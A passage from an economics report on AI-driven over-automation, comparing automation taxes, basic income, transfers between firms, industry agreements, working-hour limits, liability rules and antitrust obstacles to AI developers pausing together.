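| Tax of 0.30, returned to firms in equal sums | 35% | +6.1 | 76 |
| Tax of 0.21, paid to displaced workers | 46% | +0.8 | 78 |

The tax in the last row is lower because displaced workers spend half of it on the firms' products, which reduces the loss to rivals from 0.30 to 0.21. Workers do best in this row, but firms do slightly worse than with no tax. With the tax of 0.30, firms gain only if they get back at least 57 percent of the revenue. Owners would therefore have good reason to oppose a tax that compensated only the workers.

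The table leaves out the outside buyers. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, these buyers spend ten times one firm's original payroll, and at that level of spending the tax of 0.30 would raise the price they pay by about 6 percent.

### Retraining, profit taxes and shares for workers

Retraining reduces the demand loss by raising the income replacement rate η. If η rose from 30 to 60 percent, the demand loss would fall to 0.20 and the right tax to 0.17. Firms would automate 67 percent of their tasks, slightly more than before, but the level that is best for them jointly would rise to 50 percent. If η rose above 100 percent, the tax should become a subsidy.

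Whether governments can raise η this much is disputed. Solon and Gramm (2026) argue that earlier American programs did little for workers who had to change jobs and raised costs for everyone else. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites a more successful case, the wage insurance in an American program for workers displaced by trade. By one estimate, the insurance raised these workers' probability of employment by 8 to 17 percent and largely paid for itself.

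A tax on profits does not change how much a firm automates if the firm can deduct all its costs. If the government takes a quarter of all profit, the firm keeps three quarters of what it gains from automating the next task, and that gain still reaches zero at 65 percent. If the firm could deduct wages but not AI fees, the same tax would make the AI fee of 0.30 as expensive as 0.40 in wages, which amounts to an automation tax of 0.10.

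Giving workers shares in their firms does a little more to reduce automation. Workers spend half of their dividends on the firms' products, so a fall in profits reduces sales again, and each firm bears more of the damage it causes. But even if workers received all the profits, automation would fall only from 65 to 61 percent. No firm would start such a scheme on its own, because every dollar it shared would bring back only about 7 cents in sales.

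Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat a profit tax whose proceeds go to workers as a different case, in which automation doesn't change. This result depends on their holding the payments fixed. If the payments rose and fell with profits, the tax would have the same effect as shareholding, though that effect is so small that the distinction hardly matters.

### Whether basic income drops out too

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, with or without a job. In the layoff model, it adds a constant to spending on the firms' products. This raises a firm's sales by the same amount however many tasks it has automated, so the gain from automating one more task stays the same. If the extra profits attracted new competitors, over-automation would get slightly worse, because each firm would bear a smaller share of the spending lost through its layoffs.

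Scott Santens, a basic income campaigner, objects in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can’t Stop AI Layoffs* that "the conclusion was embedded inside the assumption". He argues that people with a secure income can afford to retrain, wait for a good job or start a business, all of which raise η. He also expects them to pay extra for things made by people, which the model cannot represent because it treats human and AI output as identical. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution against applying their result to every kind of basic income.

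Santens is right that the result follows from the assumption, but the assumption fairly describes an unconditional payment. If everyone receives 0.20, a worker has 1.20 before a layoff and 0.50 afterwards, compared with 1 and 0.30 without the payment. The worker loses 0.70 either way, and firms lose the same sales.

The payment can therefore raise η only by changing what people do after a layoff. Some would retrain for better jobs, which would raise η, while others would stay out of work for longer, which would lower it. Santens cites Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu's study of Alaska's yearly dividend, which found no effect on overall employment and some increase in part-time work. This is evidence against a mass withdrawal from work, but it doesn't measure how much of their lost pay dismissed workers recover.

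His better argument is for funding the payment by taxing automation and returning the money to everyone as "a dividend that rises as the robots do". This payment would vary with automation rather than stay constant. In the example with seven firms, the revenue from a tax of 0.21 per task would support the same spending whether it went only to displaced workers or to all workers, since all of them spend half their income on the firms' products. But the restraint on automation comes from the tax. If the same dividend were funded another way, each firm would bear even less of the loss and would automate 66.5 percent of its tasks.

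### A payment that can end

In the reverse big push, a temporary transfer can replace a permanent tax. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay the firms that keep teams.

The size of the payment depends on what one more team is worth to everyone else in the region. In the earlier example, a team's payroll is 1, and its workers spend 0.6 of it locally. If 40 of 100 firms have teams, the region keeps an average of 50 cents of each sales dollar as wages and profit, so an extra team is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the others. The transfer therefore has to raise the payoff from keeping a team by 0.30 relative to automating. Each of the 60 automated firms pays 0.12, and each of the 40 firms with teams receives 0.18. Payments and receipts both total 7.2, so the government needs no money of its own.

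| Firms with teams | An automated firm pays | A firm with a team receives | Gain from a team without the transfer | Gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| 70% | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 100% | nobody pays | 0 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

The transfer makes rebuilding a team profitable at any share of firms with teams, rather than only above the tipping share of one half. Once all firms have teams, no firm pays or receives anything, and the government can abolish the scheme because a team then earns 0.15 more than automation without it. If the automated margin were 0.40 instead of 0.30, firms would dismiss their teams as soon as the scheme ended.

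Car makers already pay each other in this way. California and China require them to hold credits for electric vehicles, and those that sell too few of these vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. Banerjee and Wang report that Chinese car makers paid each other 10.9 billion yuan for credits in 2021. A regulator can easily count electric cars, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a law office with three specialists and a lot of software still has a team.

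Rebuilding also costs money, and sometimes it is not worth it. Banerjee and Wang work out what a planner would do who wanted the highest combined income for the region's workers and firm owners over time, after the costs of reorganizing and of the workers' time. Suppose the automated margin has risen to 0.36, rebuilding a team costs three years of its payroll, and dismissing one costs nothing. Firms can reorganize every five years on average, and the planner discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The best policy then depends on how many teams are left:

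- Below 11 percent, the planner lets automation proceed, because a few isolated teams cost the region more than they bring in.
- Between 11 and 39 percent, the planner keeps the existing teams but rebuilds none, because new ones would not repay their cost.
- Above 39 percent, the planner rebuilds at every opportunity, since each new team enlarges the market for the next.

A region that still had half its teams should therefore restore the rest, but if it waited until only a quarter were left, rebuilding would no longer be worthwhile. At the original margin of 0.30, however, restoring every team is worthwhile from any starting point if it costs no more than 2.7 years of payroll. These calculations exclude the AI supplier's profits, and including them would weaken the case for rebuilding.

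### Paying firms to employ people

A subsidy for each task a worker performs affects a firm's choice in the same way as a tax on each task AI performs. In the example with seven firms, a subsidy of 0.30 would also stop automation at 35 percent. But it would cost the government almost 20 percent of the original payroll, whereas the tax would raise about 10 percent.

The employment subsidy in Fornaro and Wolf's model is instead meant to raise spending by moving income from the owners of capital to workers. The government pays part of firms' wage bills and finances this with a lump-sum tax on the owners. Fornaro and Wolf assume that the subsidy is too small to make workers cheaper than machines for any task that firms can automate, so it does not change automation. With their numbers, making workers cheaper would take a subsidy of about 24 percent at unchanged wages and interest rates.

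The subsidy can be much smaller than 24 percent and still prevent the slump. The model's equations imply that a subsidy of about 2 percent of wages would restore full employment in the long run, even if the central bank left the interest rate unchanged. A subsidy this small is enough because owners in the model spend only a small part of any extra income, which makes sales very sensitive to how income is divided. The figure could be quite different in a real economy.

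The subsidy also eases the early inflation. But when everyone already has a job, it leads workers to consume more, so the central bank has to raise interest rates and firms invest less in the machines that would make the economy richer. Fornaro and Wolf suggest that governments could get the same result as the subsidy by cutting taxes on labor.

### Older arguments for taxing robots

Economists proposed taxes on robots before the layoff model, for other reasons. In *Should robots be taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles considered workers in routine jobs who are too far into their careers to change occupation. A government would like to compensate these workers, but it can't target them with an income tax, which depends only on how much people earn. A robot tax supports the pay of routine workers in particular. The best robot tax in their model falls to zero as these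 workers retire, because younger people choose their occupations knowing about automation.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also based their case for a robot tax on inequality. They derived formulas that calculate the tax rate from evidence on how robots affect different people's wages, and estimated a rate between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They found that the rate might fall as automation advances, even while inequality grows.

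Those rates are far lower than the layoff model's, where a tax of 0.30 on a task that AI performs for 0.30 doubles the price of automation. They differ because the layoff model's tax is based on nearly all the sales that a dismissed worker's lost wages would have supported, whereas the robot taxes only supplement an income tax that already redistributes. The robot taxes would apply to a monopolist too, since they do not depend on harm to competitors.

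In the layoff model, the tax falls over time only if displaced workers recover more of their lost wages. It would fall from 0.30 to 0.17 if they recovered 60 percent, and to 0.04 if they recovered 90 percent. Spending the revenue on retraining could speed up that recovery if the retraining worked.

### What a tax authority can count

An automated task, though easy to define in a model, is hard to define in a company. Suppose an accounting firm gives its ten accountants an AI assistant, takes on twice as many clients and hires nobody. The firm may have automated half its work or made its accountants twice as productive. A new firm with two founders and no staff has never replaced anyone, even if it uses AI for work that employees would otherwise do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that tax authorities can demand payroll and purchasing records, which would at least allow an approximate measure.

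A government could tax layoffs, which are easier to observe. But the evidence so far suggests that firms adjust mostly by hiring fewer young people, which a layoff tax would miss. The tax might even reduce hiring further, because firms hire more cautiously if dismissing people later is expensive.

Another option is to tax AI use, measured in *tokens*, the small pieces of text by which suppliers bill their customers. In the layoff model, where firms use AI only to replace workers, this works as well as taxing automated tasks. In practice, it also taxes uses that don't replace workers, such as a nurse using AI to check a diagnosis. The number of tokens per task also changes with every new model, so a fixed charge per token could soon be far too high or too low. In an op-ed, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposes counting both tokens and the computing power behind them, so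 that companies cannot avoid the tax by changing how they count tokens.

A token tax would not change firms' choices in Banerjee and Wang's model, because it would raise every firm's prices in proportion and leave margins unchanged. Cheaper AI makes no difference there for the same reason.

Firms could also move the work abroad. If a foreign company offers an automated service for 0.40 per task, a domestic firm that would pay 0.60 with the tax can buy that service instead, and its worker still loses the job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a border charge like those some countries have for carbon. A government can avoid part of the problem by taxing AI where customers use it rather than where the computers are, but it still has to find out what those customers pay foreign suppliers.

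### When the rate is wrong

A tax on automation could stop useful innovation, but a charge per task stops the least useful automation first. In the example with seven firms, the tasks that firms no longer automate because of the tax would each have saved between 0.05 and 0.35 after integration costs. Firms still automate every task that would have saved more. A ban or a uniform cap would lack this advantage if some firms had much more to gain from automation than others.

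The loss from over-automation grows with the square of the distance from the best rate, so a tax that is only roughly right achieves most of the benefit. Half the right tax, 0.15, removes three quarters of the firms' loss, provided the government returns the revenue to them. A tax of 0.45 removes the same share. At 0.60, twice the right level, firms automate so little that they are no better off than without a tax.

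A wrong estimate of η is more serious. If displaced workers soon earned as much as before, the right tax would be zero, and a tax of 0.30 would do as much damage as it was meant to prevent. That tax does more good than harm only if workers recover less than about 65 percent of their lost wages. American data on earlier layoffs suggest large and lasting losses, but nobody yet has comparable figures for workers displaced by AI.

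The case for an additional tax on better AI is weaker. If AI produced more per task than a worker, firms would automate further to win customers from each other, and the tax would have to rise to offset this. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, the tax would rise from 0.30 to about 0.45 if AI produced 10 percent more. But customers also benefit from that competition, and the model's measure of welfare leaves out their gains.

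American employers pay social security contributions for their workers and nothing comparable for AI, as the economist Raghuram Rajan notes in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026). The employer's share of payroll taxes is 7.65 percent of most wages. If the wage of 1 in the example includes this tax, abolishing it would reduce the saving from automation by about 0.07, nearly a quarter of the correction needed in the model. The case for this reform depends much less on the model, because removing a tax that favors machines makes sense even if layoffs do no harm to other firms. The government would, however, have to replace the revenue.

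### Proposals in 2026

Few of the taxes under discussion in the United States would fall directly on a firm's decision to automate. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists only four that employers would pay for automating: a robot tax, equal taxation of labor and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. The other 30 would fall on data centers, chips, data, AI companies or wealth in general. Many of them aim to raise revenue, which is reasonable when about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor.

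Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act comes closer to an automation tax. Representative Casar and two other Democrats introduced it in the House on August 7, 2026 (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Large AI companies would pay a tax based on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. If they passed the tax on to customers, each automated task would cost more, but so would AI that helps people do their jobs. The tax would fund new jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

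The tax rate in Casar's bill would rise with unemployment. This fits the layoff model, in which the tax should be higher when displaced workers have trouble finding new income. The bill also covers companies that run AI models with freely available weights to reduce workforce costs. For these companies, the tax office would still have to decide what counts as replacing a worker.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September for an "AI Horizon Fund", which would use taxes on the largest technology companies' AI and digital advertising to pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). The higher benefits would raise η, so the bill's spending might do more about the trap than its advertising tax. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders published the text of a bill that would give the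 federal government a 50 percent share in leading AI companies (Bramwell 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). Public ownership of AI suppliers could return some AI fees to people who spend them, but it would not by itself change how much a bank or an insurer saves by automating.

Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, proposes an automation tax that firms could avoid by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, support for displaced workers or lower prices. The exemption for lower prices would defeat the tax's purpose in the layoff model, where competition already forces prices down as firms automate. Every firm could claim the exemption and keep automating.

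Rajan would start with a low tax on tokens and raise it as governments learn from experience. He would combine it with a tax credit for training. A third of the credit could be used in each year that the worker stays employed, even at another firm. The credit would also help with junior hiring. In the earlier accounting example, with 70 percent of trainees leaving, a credit worth slightly more than $10,000 per trainee would make training profitable again.

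Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* emphasizes insurance. Workers displaced by AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A tax on the digital sector would also fund a small cash payment to everyone, which the government could increase if jobs became scarce. The insurance would raise η without anyone having to count automated tasks, and it would cost little if few people lost their jobs. But someone would have to decide whether AI caused each layoff, unless the government offered the same insurance to everyone who lost a job.

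## Agreements, shared expectations and binding rules

Firms that regret an automation race could agree among themselves to hold back, without waiting for a government to tax them. Trust alone would sustain some of these agreements, but others would fail because a firm that believed another's promise to hold back would have an incentive to automate.

### What a promise is worth

Suppose firm A promises restraint and firm B believes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, A earns 3 from joint restraint but 4 by breaking its promise. In the assurance game these payoffs are reversed, so A does better by keeping its promise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call communication in the layoff model "cheap talk" because each firm would still gain by automating, even if all firms acknowledged that restraint would raise their profits.

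The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that talk has a weakness in the assurance game too. If A secretly intends to automate, it earns 3 when B restrains and only 2 when B automates, so A wants B to restrain whatever A plans to do. An insincere firm would therefore make the same promise as a sincere one, so B learns little from the promise.

Experiments show how much the number of players matters. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) had people in groups each choose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Everyone earned more if the group's lowest number was high, but choosing a higher number cost more. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. A person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

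In seven groups of 14 to 16 people, 31 percent chose 7 in the first round and almost nobody chose 1. Within a few rounds the lowest choice in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72 percent of people chose it. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7. As in the earlier assurance game with ten firms, cooperating takes much more trust in a larger group. If everyone else will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 requires 50 percent confidence that a single partner will also choose 7, but about 95 percent confidence in each of 14 others.

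Communication can help in such games. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann (2007) let groups of nine announce their intended numbers before playing a similar game, and these groups coordinated on high numbers much more often than groups that could not communicate.

Another part of the 1990 experiment is less encouraging for temporary remedies. When the experimenters removed the cost of choosing a high number, nearly everyone chose 7. Once they restored the cost, the groups fell back to 1. The transfer that Banerjee and Wang propose for the reverse big push would also end once firms have rebuilt their teams. Their firms are less likely to relapse, because one firm that automates hardly affects the market, whereas one person who chose 1 ruined the round for the whole group. Still, a government would be wise to announce the transfer's end well in advance and be ready to restart it.

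### Agreements that shrink

In the layoff model, firms need an agreement that someone enforces. Suppose *M* of *N* firms sign one and choose the automation rate that is best for them jointly. They then take account of *M*/*N* of the sales that each automated task destroys. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the members still automate more than is best for the whole industry, by

ℓ(1 − *M*/*N*)/*k*,

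where ℓ is the demand loss per task and *k* measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate. The gap closes only if every firm joins. The firms outside the agreement automate as much as before, because their best choice doesn't depend on what others do.

In the earlier example with seven firms, ℓ is 0.35 and *k* is 1. The table gives profits relative to no automation, as a percentage of a firm's original payroll.

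| Firms in the agreement | Tasks members automate | Member's profit | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | +1.6 |
| 2 | 60% | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 55% | +2.1 | +3.1 |
| 4 | 50% | +2.8 | +4.6 |
| 5 | 45% | +3.6 | +6.6 |
| 6 | 40% | +4.8 | +9.1 |
| 7 | 35% | +6.1 | – |

All seven firms want the full agreement to exist, but each would rather be outside it. A firm that leaves the group of seven raises its earnings from 6.1 to 9.1 if the other six keep to the agreement. A firm also gains by leaving a group of six, five or four. In a group of three, it gains nothing by leaving because it would earn 2.1 either way. Even with perfect enforcement among the members, a voluntary agreement here would shrink to three firms, and the industry would automate 61 percent of its tasks instead of 65.

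Workers could also bargain with their own employer, for instance over severance pay. Severance pay makes automation more expensive for the firm and preserves some of the displaced workers' spending. But rival firms bear most of the lost sales, and neither they nor their staff take part in the negotiation.

A firm that settles alone also loses money. If it agrees to pay 0.21 of a year's wage for each job it automates and its six rivals pay nothing, its result falls from a gain of 1.6 percent of payroll to a loss of 9.1 percent. If all seven firms pay the same severance, each automates 46 percent of its tasks and still gains 0.8 percent. An automation tax of 0.21 whose revenue goes to displaced workers produces the same outcome. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right that bargaining firm by firm cannot solve the problem, but a union that negotiates with the whole industry could come much closer.

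### Whether repeated dealings help

Firms compete in the same markets year after year, so a firm that breaks an agreement to limit automation might expect its rivals to break it too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this threat would deter firms. Automation is expensive to reverse, so punishment cannot undo it, and cheating is harder to detect and punish when there are many firms.

Dasdan (2026), in a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives an exact condition that allows a test of this claim. Let *G* be what a firm gains in one period by cheating while the others cooperate, and let *v* be what cooperation is worth to it per period. The threat to end cooperation for good is enough to deter cheating if

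*G*/*v* ≤ ψδ/(1 − δ),

where ψ is the chance that the others notice and δ is the value today of a dollar next period.

In the seven-firm example, a firm that breaks the full agreement gains 4.5 percent of its payroll in the first year. Once the others follow, it loses the 4.5 percent a year that the agreement was worth, so *G*/*v* is 1. If firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, the agreement holds as long as rivals have at least a 10 percent chance of noticing a breach within a year. Adding firms does not change *G*/*v* in this version of the model, so an agreement is harder to sustain in a larger industry mainly because cheating is harder to spot.

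Irreversible automation is less of an obstacle to mutual restraint than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest. Rivals can deter a firm from abandoning restraint by threatening to automate as well, which they can do at any time, even if the firm's own automation can't be undone. But firms that wrongly suspect a rival and automate in retaliation cannot easily return to restraint. The threat is also weaker if the first firm to automate wins customers permanently, or if its rivals need several years to respond. Repeated dealings could therefore sustain restraint among a few firms that can observe each other's staffing, but probably not among thousands of accounting offices.

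Firms may not always carry out their threats to punish a breach. In an experiment reported in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against an AI chatbot. Participants who could communicate kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. If firms did the same, then in the example the chance of noticing a breach would have to be 20 percent instead of 10. The participants were not deciding whether to adopt AI, though, and managers who answer to shareholders may be less forgiving.

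### Pledges, deposits and audits

A firm can avoid being the only one to hold back by signing a pledge that binds it only if enough others sign. In the seven-firm example, if the agreement is void unless all seven join, a firm that refuses gets 1.6 instead of 6.1, so it can't gain by staying out while the others hold back. The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer had such a clause. It took effect only once at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of those substances, had ratified it.

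It is hard for the other firms to make believable a refusal to go ahead without a holdout. If one firm holds out, the remaining six would each earn 4.8 by going ahead without it and only 1.6 by giving up. The holdout may therefore bet that they will go ahead, which would earn it 9.1.

AI developers have made conditional statements of this kind. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner", according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Taken at its word, Anthropic is in an assurance game, although Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave the situation the other name. But the statement cost Anthropic nothing, and a developer that meant to race ahead could have written it too. (An open letter in 2023 asked all developers to pause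 large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, and no developer paused.)

Firms can make an agreement expensive to break by each leaving a deposit with a third party and forfeiting it if they cheat. In the two-firm prisoner's dilemma, cheating always adds 1 to a firm's profit, so if each firm deposits 1.5, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The deposit has to be larger if some breaches go unnoticed. If an auditor catches only one breach in four, the deposit must exceed 4. With the same detection rate in the seven-firm example, where cheating is worth 4.5 percent of payroll a year, each firm would have to deposit more than 18 percent of its payroll.

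Auditors can also decide when a commitment takes effect. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test AI models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Developers have to hold back only when there is evidence of a risk, so they give up less by joining this scheme than by joining a general slowdown.

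Fines for breaking an agreement may deter firms from joining it. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) simulates firms that choose between a more profitable and a less profitable technology and share the market if they choose the same one. Before choosing, two firms can pay a fee and commit to different technologies, with the firm that gets the more profitable one compensating the other. In one version, each firm earns 2 if both adopt the more profitable technology and 2.5 if both honor the commitment. For the same budget, rewarding firms that kept the commitment produced more coordination than fining those that broke it, especially when the budget was small.

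The result only partly applies to agreements on restraint. These firms gain by doing different things from one another, whereas a layoff agreement requires every firm to do the same thing. The firms in the result also copy whichever strategy has been doing well instead of working out their best choice. Finally, someone has to pay for rewards, while deposits cost honest firms little more than the lost interest.

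### Industry-wide agreements with workers

The 2023 contract between the Writers Guild of America and the Hollywood studios set industry-wide rules on AI. Studios could not treat AI output as literary or source material, a classification that would have reduced a writer's credit and pay. They had to disclose when material given to writers came from AI, and they could not require writers to use AI tools. The contract ran until May 2026.

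The studios could still use AI. But a studio that hired a writer to rework an AI-drafted script could not pay the writer less on the grounds that AI had written the original. The contract therefore reduced the saving from automation for several hundred companies at once, so that no signatory could undercut another. Producers outside the contract could still undercut the signatories, like the outsiders in the layoff model.

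Few industries are organized like this. Most accountants and programmers in the United States have no union, and a union with members at only one firm has the same problem as a firm that is the only one to pay severance.

### Limits on working hours

If AI makes people more productive instead of replacing them, firms can shorten the working week or produce more. Dasdan models this choice. Suppose ten equal firms share a fixed revenue of 1,000 in proportion to their output, and new tools make each hour of work 50 percent more productive. A firm can cut hours by a third and produce as much as before, or keep its hours and expand. Staff get the same pay either way. Energy and equipment cost each firm 20 at the old hours and proportionally less at shorter ones. A firm's revenue minus these costs is then:

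| | All others cut hours | All others expand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut hours** | 86.7 | 55.6 |
| **Expand** | 122.9 | 80.0 |

Each firm expands regardless of what the others do, so all end up with 80 instead of 86.7, and their workers miss out on the shorter week. Repeated dealings help less here than in the layoff model. Cheating brings 36.2, while cooperation is worth only 6.7 a year, so at a discount rate of 10 percent, cooperation holds only if rivals have at least a 54 percent chance of noticing a breach within the year.

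The dilemma arises only if a firm that holds back alone would lose more revenue than it would save in running costs. Dasdan proves that universal expansion is the only equilibrium exactly when this holds for every firm. Offices easily meet this condition because an extra hour costs them little in energy and equipment. But low running costs also leave firms with little to gain from a joint limit. If those costs were 2 instead of 20, joint restraint would add only 0.7 to each firm's result, and workers would get nearly all of the gain.

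The assumption of fixed revenue obscures what buyers would lose from a limit on hours. When all ten firms expand, buyers get 50 percent more for the same money, and the limit would take that gain away. Dasdan acknowledges that the model leaves buyers out and cannot establish a loss to society as a whole. Many buyers are also workers, who might well choose some mix of cheaper goods and more free time.

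France set its legal working week at 35 hours in laws passed in 1998 and 2000. Employees may work longer, but the employer has to pay a premium for the additional hours, by default 25 percent for the first eight. Dasdan notes that the law has many exceptions and that actual hours often exceed the nominal limit.

A limit on weekly hours could worsen the problem where AI replaces workers. If staff keep their weekly pay while working fewer hours, each task they do costs more. In the seven-firm layoff example, a 10 percent rise in the wage per task would increase automation from 65 to about 75 percent. A shorter week helps most where firms still need people to use the AI.

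### Safety standards and liability

A government can also require a safeguard that each firm wants the others to have. In the earlier example of two connected firms, each lost 280 if neither protected itself. If protection costs 185, the rule is needed only until both firms have adopted protection, because neither would drop it while the other kept it. If protection costs 250, both firms still gain from the rule, but each would drop its protection once the rule ended. So the same requirement can be temporary in one industry and permanent in another, depending on the cost of compliance.

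California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It mostly lets developers choose their own level of safety. The law suits an assurance game, in which developers mainly need to see what the others are doing. It does less in a prisoner's dilemma, because the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a developer gained $10 million by skipping its final tests, so it would skip them and pay the fine. It could also publish a framework that didn't require them.

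Liability instead raises what an accident costs the developer. In that example, having to compensate victims could push this cost above $300 million, the threshold at which developers choose to test, without an official having to specify which tests to run.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving that the maker was negligent, and courts may presume a product was defective when the technology makes this excessively hard to prove. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it gives no claim to a shop that loses customers because other firms laid off their staff, or to an applicant whom a shared hiring tool rejects everywhere.

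### When restraint is illegal

An agreement among competitors to hold back on adopting AI may break the law. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, an approach called the rule of reason. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn them without hearing any justification.

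The layoff model shows why buyers need this protection. In the earlier example with 100 jobs, an agreement not to automate would quadruple the firms' combined profit and raise the price by about 40 percent. A judge would have trouble distinguishing this agreement from a cartel. Agreements to hold back technology can also harm the public directly. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

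Felstead considers how antitrust law would apply to AI developers that want to pause together. A court might see the pause as a limit on output and condemn it per se. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defense. In a 1978 case, engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on "the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers that each decide independently to pause face little legal risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend than a direct agreement, but still risky. The commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause hold are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

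Firms face less legal risk when they bargain with a union, because American law largely exempts genuine collective bargaining from antitrust rules, even when employers negotiate as a group. Ten firms that could not lawfully agree among themselves to keep their staff could probably make that promise to a union representing those workers, as long as the deal did not serve to fix prices or shut out competitors.

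On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that AI developers cooperate on slowing down, and within hours the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the four companies made an illegal deal that reduces the value of paid subscriptions. American law generally allows a company to follow a rival's public example if the two have no agreement, so the case may depend largely on whether the court sees the four statements as separate decisions.

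Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). AI companies have nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

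Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. Many preferred guidance from the agencies, including letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. Such a letter would not stop customers or state governments from suing. In February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include a safe harbor for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

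A general safe harbor for small collaborations would do less. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* recommends protecting collaborations whose members have a combined market share of up to 20 percent. The leading AI developers' combined share almost certainly exceeds that. In the layoff model, members with a fifth of the market would take account of only a fifth of the damage they do, so the agreements this rule protects would hardly reduce automation.

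Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The law would also bind developers that would never sign an agreement. Congress would have to define the thresholds, and in June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that it would do so soon.
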